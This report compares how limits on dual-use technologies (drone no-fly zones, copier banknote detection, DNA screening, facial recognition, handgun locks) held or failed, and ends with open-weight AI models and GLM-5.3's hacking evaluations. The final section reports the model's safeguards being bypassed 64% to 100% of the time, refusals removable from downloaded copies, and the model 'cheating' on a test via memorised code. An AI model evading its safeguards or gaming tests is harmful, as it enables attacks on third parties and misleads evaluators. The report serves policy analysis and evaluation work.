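The FAA told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". It punishes pilots instead. *FAA Steps Up Drone Enforcement in 2025*, for example, reports that the agency revoked the licence of someone who flew a drone in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home.

Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025), researchers working for the FAA, predicted in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* that DJI's removal of geofencing would probably lead to more flights into protected areas. Their sensors had detected some suspicious flights before the removal, including one that started at a fast-food restaurant and crossed a federal prison in Indiana. An older study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had found that geofencing deterred few unauthorised flights unless it strictly blocked them (AVweb's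 *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*). If so, DJI's new warnings will deter few of them.

The data since then don't show a clear increase. ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) gives the FAA's national totals as 1,674 reported sightings in 2024 and 1,859 in 2025, a rise of 11%. But there were 919 in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than in the first half of 2025, when the quarterly figures in Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) imply there were about 1,020. The doubling in Magill's title is mostly seasonal, because people fly drones more in warm weather.

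These reports are a poor measure of what drones do. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near Kennedy Airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The counts also leave out flights over prisons and power stations that are far from any airport. The removal probably took effect gradually, because owners kept the old zones until they accepted an update. It may have had little effect, or the data may be too crude to show the effect it had.

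Governments have begun to take over the job. The FAA has proposed letting operators of critical sites apply for legal no-fly zones over their property (sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026)). In November 2026 the Department of Transportation set up a process for choosing equipment that can detect, disable or take control of unauthorised drones, partly because of what drones had done in recent wars, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Much of this equipment does what DJI's software used to do for free, but at public expense and on other companies' drones as well.

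### Stopping sales to a war

DJI also tried to limit who could buy its drones. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov accused Russian troops of using DJI products to guide missiles. Angry comments filled the company's social media pages, and a week later MediaMarktSaturn, a large German retailer, stopped selling DJI products (TechNode's *DJI to temporarily suspend all business activities in Russia and Ukraine* (2022)).

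On 26 April 2022, DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its "compliance requirements" (DJI, 2022). It also told reporters that it wanted to make a statement about its principles, according to Gordon's *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (2022). The company had already refused to customise drones for military use, according to ZDNet's *DJI temporarily suspends operations in Russia and Ukraine* (2022). The order of events suggests that DJI was partly worried about its brand, although it may also have been worried about sanctions. The suspension probably cost it only a small share of its worldwide sales.

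DJI's drones kept reaching the front because volunteers, charities and traders bought them in countries where DJI still sold them and shipped them on. Resellers had promised not to supply customers who clearly planned to use the drones in war, but a shop can't easily tell what a buyer plans to do with a drone. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the country was buying about 60% of the world's output of DJI's Mavic drones. Soldiers on both sides also installed altered software that removed flight restrictions and made the pilot harder to locate.

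Almost three years after the suspension, Hunterbrook described the Mavic 3 Pro as heavily used in Ukraine for scouting and dropping grenades. Soldiers and photographers wanted it for much the same reasons. It hovers steadily, sends back clear pictures from far away and takes very little training to fly. DJI could not have removed those abilities without ruining the product.

### Weapons from racing parts

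Armed first-person-view (FPV) drones came from another part of the hobby, drone racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Hobbyists bought the frame, motors, camera, radio and flight computer separately, and downloaded free software to fly the drone. Workshops in Ukraine and Russia assemble similar parts, and soldiers fly the armed drones straight into their targets.

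No single company could have prevented this, because many factories make interchangeable versions of each part and volunteers publish open-source flight software, which anyone can copy and change. One such program, ArduPilot, grew out of a hobby website called DIY Drones. Its developers promise not to knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon, but their licence lets people use the code for any purpose. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in Operation Spiderweb, in which drones hidden in lorries attacked bombers at Russian air bases.

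Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year, according to Ukrainian estimates. *How FPV Drones Created a New Defence Industry in Ukraine* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) gives figures for 2025 and for current capacity from Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian arms industry association. *Ukraine Has Made 8–9 Million FPV Drones This Year* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) includes an estimate of 2026 output from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, and Ukrainian intelligence's figure for Russia. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's total for all kinds of drones.

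| What the figure covers | Number of drones |
|---|---|
| FPV drones that Ukraine's forces received in 2025 | 3 million |
| Ukraine's capacity to make FPV drones, August 2026 | More than 8 million a year |
| Ukraine's FPV output in 2026, Firsov's estimate | 8 to 9 million |
| Ukraine's output of all drones, July 2026 | 10 million a year |
| FPV drones that Russia plans to make in 2026 | 7.3 million |

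These figures all come from Ukrainians, who have reason to impress their allies, and companies may make fewer drones than they have the capacity to make. Even so, the figures are fairly consistent. Fedirko says more than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, so the average company could make about 50,000 a year.

The drones are also very cheap. Chiu (2026) reports in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that one drone destroyed a Russian helicopter worth 47,500 times as much. The cost advantage is usually smaller because many FPV drones miss. Still, Fedirko attributes about 60% of Russian losses in 2025 to FPV drones.

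Government orders raised demand to millions of drones a year, more than hobbyists alone would ever have bought. In the first half of 2026 the Ukrainian state signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, roughly $7.5 billion, and FPV drones were the largest category. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the state's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Other European governments paid for part of this. DJI's refusal to make weapons could not stop an army from paying other companies to build them out of standard parts, and it may have helped those companies by leaving them the business.

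Armies are now paying for drones that need less help from a pilot. Radio jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone during the last few hundred metres of an attack. With automatic target tracking, the pilot selects a target on the screen and an onboard computer steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that needed five to ten drones per hit would then need one or two.

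Some of this guidance also builds on open-source work. Auterion, whose founder created the free flight software PX4, agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, and the Pentagon paid for them. Britain has since signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data, which British companies will use to develop swarms of AI-controlled drones.

### How drones differ from AI models

An attack drone destroys itself, so an army has to keep buying motors, batteries and cameras, most of which come from China. WBUR's guests note that even American and European drone makers depend on Chinese components. Governments can therefore interfere with the supply. China restricted exports of some drones and parts in 2023 and tightened the rules in 2024. The restrictions probably raised prices and caused delays, but Ukraine still went on to make several times the one million drones that Zelensky announced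 as a target at the end of 2023. By contrast, once an AI model's weights are public, people can copy them at almost no cost and without shipping anything through customs.

Governments can also ban a drone because of its physical features. The American communications regulator has proposed barring foreign drones that carry lidar, a laser sensor that maps the surroundings, and calls the technology "military-grade" (Tom's Hardware, *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US*, 2026). Officials can see whether a drone has a laser sensor, but they would have to test an AI model to find out whether it can break into computers, and they might still miss the ability.

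Most FPV drones can carry a few kilograms at most over a limited distance, which restricts the damage each one can do. An army that wants to do ten times the damage needs roughly ten times as many drones. A criminal with a capable hacking model could attack many networks at once by running more copies of it, without an army's budget.

AI companies are better placed than DJI was, though, in two respects. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, tighten a filter overnight and close an account, whereas DJI loses track of a drone once it sells it. And a small workshop can assemble a good drone from cheap parts, but it can't train a leading AI model, which takes far more money and computing power. It has to start from a model that a larger developer has released or failed to protect.

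## Which limits held in earlier technologies with civil and harmful uses?

The drone maker DJI gave up its American no-fly zones after years of complaints from professional customers, and its French and American rivals had never copied them. Makers of colour copiers, synthetic DNA, facial recognition and handguns have also limited their products. The copier limit has lasted about 30 years, while the handgun limit failed within about a year.

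### Colour copiers and banknotes

By the early 1990s an office colour copier could produce a passable banknote. After central banks asked for help, manufacturers began to build in detectors that recognise banknotes and stop the copy. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that makes them easier to detect. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out the pattern by experimenting with a copier that would not copy banknotes.

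A group of central banks then developed a separate detector for home computers and supplied it to software companies. Adobe put it into the 2003 version of Photoshop without telling customers, some of whom found out when the program would not open a scan of a banknote. They complained about secret code and asked what else Adobe might block. Adobe kept the detector, and there is no sign that it lost much business.

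Blocking sharp copies of banknotes takes almost nothing from honest users, because very few people need one. The software companies also did not have to develop the banknote detector themselves. Central banks design the notes, so they can add a mark for the detector to find. A request for help with a cyberattack carries no such mark, and it often looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security tester.

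The limit is easy to get around in software, because GIMP, a free image editor, has no banknote detector and anyone can use it to open a scanned banknote. But a counterfeiter still needs a suitable printer and paper, and a shop assistant who doesn't notice the missing watermark. Many colour laser printers also add tiny yellow dots that identify the machine, which helps the police trace a forgery.

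People have kept printing counterfeit money despite the detectors in copiers and printers. In 1995 digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes that American authorities recovered. By 2014 inkjet and laser printers produced more than half. The detectors may have prevented a larger increase, particularly by stopping people who would have tried the office copier out of curiosity. But the limit probably lasted because it bothered nobody, so its survival doesn't show that it was effective.

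### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also refuse a small set of products, though a dangerous order is much harder to recognise than a banknote. A biologist sends in a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus this way, from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first precautions to screening software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. Screening was still inadequate in 2006, when a journalist from The Guardian ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and received it at his home.

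In 2009 leading suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Most laboratories never notice the screening because they don't order anything in the database, and those that do order such material can usually show why they need it.

DNA suppliers notice the cost of screening orders. The staff profile *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the fixed cost of screening takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. For example, if screening an order cost $5, that would be 1% of the price of a $500 gene but 10% of the price of a $50 one. A supplier that doesn't screen can therefore undercut one that does, and the percentage difference grows as the technology improves and prices fall.

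Consortium members have an estimated 80% of the world market, so NTI concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the same figure. The figure is rough, because some companies outside the consortium screen their orders and a company's share of sales may differ from its share of orders. Even if it is accurate, screening 80% of orders may prevent much less than 80% of the danger, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

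Consortium membership doesn't guarantee that screening works, either. In 2023, researchers in Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six, including consortium members, sent the fragments. The researchers did not build the virus, which takes considerable skill, and the suppliers broke no law.

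People can also disguise an order by using AI to redesign a toxin so that its gene no longer resembles the one in the database. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs that their developers had recently patched to detect such redesigns. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The results are encouraging for the software, but the study did not test how many suppliers use it well.

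### From a voluntary limit to a partial law

The American government has been using its research grants to make screening compulsory in stages. ASPR's official summary, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, describes a rule that federally funded biologists should buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026.

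The new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, is much stricter. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified program has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

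The policy doesn't apply to private buyers. A supplier that serves both private buyers and buyers the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. *The US Introduces New Rules for Regulating Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science, relays other objections from American biosecurity experts. Esvelt worries that someone could buy pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many older benchtop machines are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back. NIST also has a lot to do in under a year, with no guarantee of enough money.

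The rule on reporting may matter as much as the rule on screening, because a supplier that only declines a sale leaves the customer free to try another company. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a plan from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that target were met and somebody tried to order a dangerous sequence from five suppliers chosen at random, there would be a 41% chance that at least one failed to recognise it. But at least one of the five would almost certainly recognise it, and under the new policy verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

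Closing the gap for private buyers would take a law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. It went to committee in January. A House bill followed in August and is also in committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) reviews similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

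Many of the companies want a law requiring screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for one (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support the law, since it would impose the same costs on rivals that skip screening. Companies in the model by Laufer and colleagues also earned more under a rule that bound everyone. Supporting the law was even easier for the AI companies, because others would pay for the screening.

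The voluntary limit has lasted 17 years, but the companies that kept it now want the government to enforce it. They probably couldn't have kept it so long if many customers had wanted to buy smallpox.

### Google, IBM and the police

Facial recognition is a harder test because honest customers want the dangerous capability. A face search engine that helps the police find a murderer can also help a stalker find a stranger's name and home.

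In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built technology of this kind but decided not to release it because he worried about how people might misuse it. Google gave up a new product but didn't have to take anything away from existing customers.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales or use of their facial recognition technology in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its face-matching service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use, and Congress has not passed such a law.

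Brand risk explains the timing well, since all three companies announced their decisions within four days, at the height of the protests. The police were a small market for them, so the decisions cost them fairly little revenue. IBM's limit also had exceptions. In 2023 the company won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British government, including face matching for the police and immigration officers.

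The police still had facial recognition after the withdrawals. Specialist companies had sold them systems for years, mostly for searching mugshots and other official photographs. One start-up was already selling the much broader search that Google had withheld.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and converts each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the program returns other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Hamilton (2026) explains in a federal appeals court opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, that the results may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion.

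Clearview could build its face-search tool without Google's permission or technology because people had already put their photographs online and researchers had published face-matching methods. It also had no consumer brand to protect. The people in its database were not its customers, so they could not boycott it, and most had not heard of the company before The New York Times exposed it in January 2020.

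People in Clearview's database could sue, and regulators could act for them. Illinois has an unusually strong law on biometric data, which lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under that law by agreeing not to give private parties access to its database unless it complied with the law's requirements, such as consent (ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*). Clearview had once sold to private businesses, but according to Hamilton it has served only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement, if not earlier. The law therefore limited the product, but it left Clearview free to sell to government agencies, the kind of sale that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had just renounced.

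The same Illinois law had a different effect on richer companies. Facebook paid $650 million over its use of face scanning, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million. Facebook closed its face-recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Clearview was too poor to face the same threat. The mediator in a later class action found that it could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, which would have been enough to pay $1,000 each to fewer than 2% of the people of Illinois.

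The lawyers in that case therefore settled for the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million, so the people whose faces the company had copied would get more money if its business grew. Two of them objected that the deal did nothing to stop the invasion of privacy that the case was about. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval of the settlement because nobody had separately represented people outside four favoured states. It found nothing inherently wrong with paying people in equity or letting Clearview carry on.

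European regulators have had trouble collecting their fines. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data, but in 2025 Clearview had still not paid the fine or deleted the data (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*). Britain fined it £7.5 million the same year as Italy. A tribunal sided with the British regulator in October 2025, but Clearview then got permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The company was still fighting in October 2026 (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). It argued that an order to delete the data could end its business, which suggests that such an order would threaten it more than the fine if Britain could enforce it.

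Clearview has survived all this without great commercial success. In early 2025 it had about $16 million in annual recurring revenue and was not yet profitable (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*). The Italian fine alone was larger than that revenue. The company replaced its founder as chief executive and sought more business from the federal government, which it had struggled to win.

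Clearview AI received a $9.2 million contract in September 2025 to give the US immigration enforcement agency access to more than 50 billion images for facial recognition (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*). That is more than half of the company's annual revenue at the start of that year, though the contract may run for several years. The border agency signed a $225,000 deal in February 2026 (BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*). In March the Army's special forces command ordered five licences for $15,750 each, or $78,750 in total (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*).

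Clearview AI's product is also becoming more capable. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an AI tool that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates. Google's refusal to offer face search in 2011 may have kept it out of millions of ordinary people's phones for a while, which has some value, but the police and a company willing to be unpopular still got it.

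### The Smith & Wesson boycott

When Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, accepted limits on its products, its competitors were already selling handguns without those limits. Nobody had to supply an ability that the limited products lacked.

By early 2000, about 30 American cities and counties had sued gun makers over the costs of gun violence, and the Clinton administration was threatening to sue too. That March, Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the federal government and several states and cities. The company promised to fit locks to its guns, add hidden serial numbers and put 2% of its revenue into guns that only an authorised user could fire. It also promised to supply only dealers who followed a code of conduct. The code required dealers to wait for every background check to finish before completing a sale, and to make anyone buying several handguns wait two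 weeks for all but the first. In return, the governments agreed to drop their lawsuits or not to bring them.

Smith & Wesson's commercial reason for signing was fear of lawsuits, and the company misjudged its customers. The National Rifle Association accused it of surrender. Gun owners stopped buying its products, and some dealers stopped stocking them. That summer the company halted production at two factories for several weeks. No other major manufacturer signed, so customers who disliked the terms could buy another brand.

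In May 2001 the British owner, Tomkins, sold the company for $15 million plus the assumption of $30 million in debt. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987. The boycott was only one cause of the fall in price, because the lawsuits also made any gun maker a risky purchase. The George W. Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and the company abandoned most of it.

The locks alone probably would not have ruined the company, since many gun owners keep their weapons locked up and the firm that bought Smith & Wesson made gun locks. But customers saw the agreement as helping politicians who wanted to restrict guns in general. Buyers of AI models are less likely to see a restriction as an attack on their way of life, so they would probably react more mildly. Still, the programmers and security testers who objected to Fable 5's filters show that customers can resent a limit that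 protects other people.

Congress then removed most of the threat of lawsuits that had produced the agreement. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. It still allows some, such as suits over defective guns and suits against sellers who knowingly break sales or marketing laws. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue Remington, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the act blocked Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other companies over guns that reached drug cartels.

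The act did adopt one of the cheaper ideas from 2000, requiring dealers to provide a lock or other safety device with every handgun they sell to the public. This requirement has lasted. It applies to every brand, so customers can't avoid it by switching manufacturers, and they don't have to use the lock.

### Why some limits lasted

The two limits that have lasted longest, on copying banknotes and on ordering dangerous DNA, are the two that ordinary customers hardly notice. Gun buyers noticed the Smith & Wesson agreement at once and could punish the company for it. Volvo's speed cap and DJI's no-fly zones fit the same pattern, though so few cases can't prove a rule. Volvo's drivers lost a few minutes on a long journey, while DJI's professional customers lost paid work.

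A limit can fail even when it takes little away from customers. Google's decision took away nothing its customers already had, but Clearview still built the product. Once an outsider supplies the missing ability, the potential harm depends on what else a person has to do. Someone with image software that doesn't block banknotes still has to make a convincing note and spend it, and someone with unscreened DNA still has to turn it into a working virus. But a face search gives a stalker the victim's name immediately, with no difficult step left.

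A limit is also more likely to hold if someone outside the industry has a permanent interest in it. Central banks will want to prevent counterfeiting for as long as they issue cash, so they maintain the detection system regardless of Adobe's profits. Protesters persuaded IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to act in 2020, but public attention faded and Congress never passed the law Microsoft had asked for.

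Central banks asked for the limit in one of the four cases, and lawsuits forced it in another. Protests and worries about misuse led to the limits on facial recognition, and the DNA suppliers set theirs because they feared what their own products might do. None of these limits began because customers refused to buy a product that endangered strangers.

By these standards, an AI company's refusal to help with pathogens is reasonably likely to hold. It affects few customers, and a person who gets the information elsewhere must still do difficult laboratory work. A limit on finding security flaws is more like the one on face search, because many honest customers want the ability, and an AI agent that has found a flaw may also be able to carry out the rest of the attack.

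| | Copying banknotes | Ordering dangerous DNA | Facial recognition | Handguns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the limit | Manufacturers, at the request of central banks | The main suppliers | Google in 2011; IBM, Amazon and Microsoft in 2020 | Smith & Wesson, to end lawsuits |
| Cost to ordinary buyers | Almost none | Very small, though suppliers pay for screening | None for consumers, but the police lost some suppliers | Locks, waits and fewer dealers |
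| Could outsiders supply the ability? | Yes, in software, but a forger still has to make a convincing note | Yes, from suppliers that don't screen | Yes, Clearview did | Yes, every rival did |
| Did law replace the limit? | No, though counterfeiting was always a crime | Partly, for federally funded buyers from 2027 | Partly, through state privacy laws | No, the 2005 act shielded gun makers but required locks |
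| Result by 2026 | Still in place after about 30 years | Still in place after 17 years, with gaps | Mostly kept by the large companies, but police buy from others | Collapsed in about a year |
| Main reason | Nobody minds it, and central banks maintain it | Few customers want what it blocks | A start-up with no consumer brand met the demand | Customers punished the company and could easily switch |

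## Do open weights and fine-tuning remove the limits?

When Google decided not to release face search, Clearview had to build its own. Somebody who wants an AI model with fewer limits may have much less work to do. If a developer has published a strong model's weights, the expensive training is already done and anyone can download the result for free.

### What a developer can no longer do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's users, improve its filters or withdraw it. People can share copies of the model and run them on private machines.

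When the American government objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off, train a better filter and put it back on sale 19 days later. If a government objects to an open-weight model, the developer can delete the weights from its own page, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep using and sharing them.

Publishing a model's weights weakens commercial incentives, because customers, courts and newspapers mostly react after something has gone wrong. xAI could respond to the scandal over Grok's images by restricting the feature and blocking some requests, but a company that has published its model's weights can only be more careful with its next model. It therefore has to predict the worst misuse before release, including misuse with tools and training methods that don't exist yet.

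The developer keeps some influence over people who don't run the model themselves. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose coding and hacking scores rose together, needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3*. Most people will therefore pay a hosting company to run it, and that company can filter their requests. But an attacker can rent suitable computers and run a private copy.

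### Why companies publish weights anyway

Open weights attract customers. According to AISI, customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not to change. A hospital might choose an open model so that patient records never leave the building. A business that builds a product on an open model also doesn't have to worry that the developer will retire it, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

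Open models are usually cheaper too. AISI compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. Competition probably explains part of the difference, because any hosting company can offer an open model and undercut the developer's own price.

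A company that releases a free model can hurt its rivals more than itself. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. But free models could undercut the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which do sell access.

Smaller developers also have little revenue to lose. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body for AI. CAISI also reports that Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion at its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were clearly paying for expected growth. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3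 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* links an earlier rally in Z.ai's shares to the attention GLM-5.2 received for coming closer to American models in coding. Being known for the best open model may therefore be worth more to Z.ai than the extra fees it could charge for a closed one.

The developer can still sell services around a free model. Z.ai sells coding subscriptions, and alongside GLM-5.3 it launched OpenVuln, which scans customers' programs for security flaws (ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). The licence for GLM-5.3 may help protect this business. ITHome reports that anyone may run, fine-tune and make money from the model, but organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion need a safety review if they want to offer it as a service to others. That rule makes some sense for safety, because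 a huge cloud company would reach the most users, though it does nothing about criminals. It also slows down the companies best able to take Z.ai's hosting customers.

Publishing the weights may even reduce the damages a developer expects to pay. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can use OpenAI's records against it. But when someone runs a model privately, the developer has no record of that use, so a victim would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used.

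### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model's hacking skills, in controlled environments. Z.ai was partly responding to a danger it had created, since it had trained the model to find flaws.

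In ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no Chinese company that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. According to the same report, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy, and the user can remove them.

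Z.ai's two-week delay could not fix this, though it gave the security partners a little time to find and repair flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills. OpenAI competes with these models, so he had a commercial reason for the warning as well as a safety one.

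Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have disliked the delay, but they may equally have expected a better model. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

### What the testers found

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. A gap of six attempts could easily be due to chance. Less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test.

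Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but scores from other testers support the same conclusion. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1%. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 is 54.4%. Z.ai may test slightly more generously than CAISI, since it gave the older GLM-5.2 24.4% and CAISI gave it 21.4%. Even if GLM-5.3's score were three points lower, it would be much closer to Mythos Preview's than to Opus 4.8's.

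By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 78% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. In another test, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-building tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

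The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. In 13 simulated scenarios, based partly on real incidents, the model had to choose a route into a network, complete a series of dependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to be further behind on long attacks than on single exploits.

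In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. A model that remembers the original program may be able to spot what the testers changed. That would not help it find a real flaw that was already in the original program, so such tests can overstate a model's ability to find new flaws. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

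A test by the research group Epoch AI is closer to what a criminal might try. Firefox is an open-source browser, so its developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. Anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Browser makers can reduce this danger by shipping updates sooner, whichever model the attacker uses.

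All of these attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with little effort. The model didn't refuse any of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

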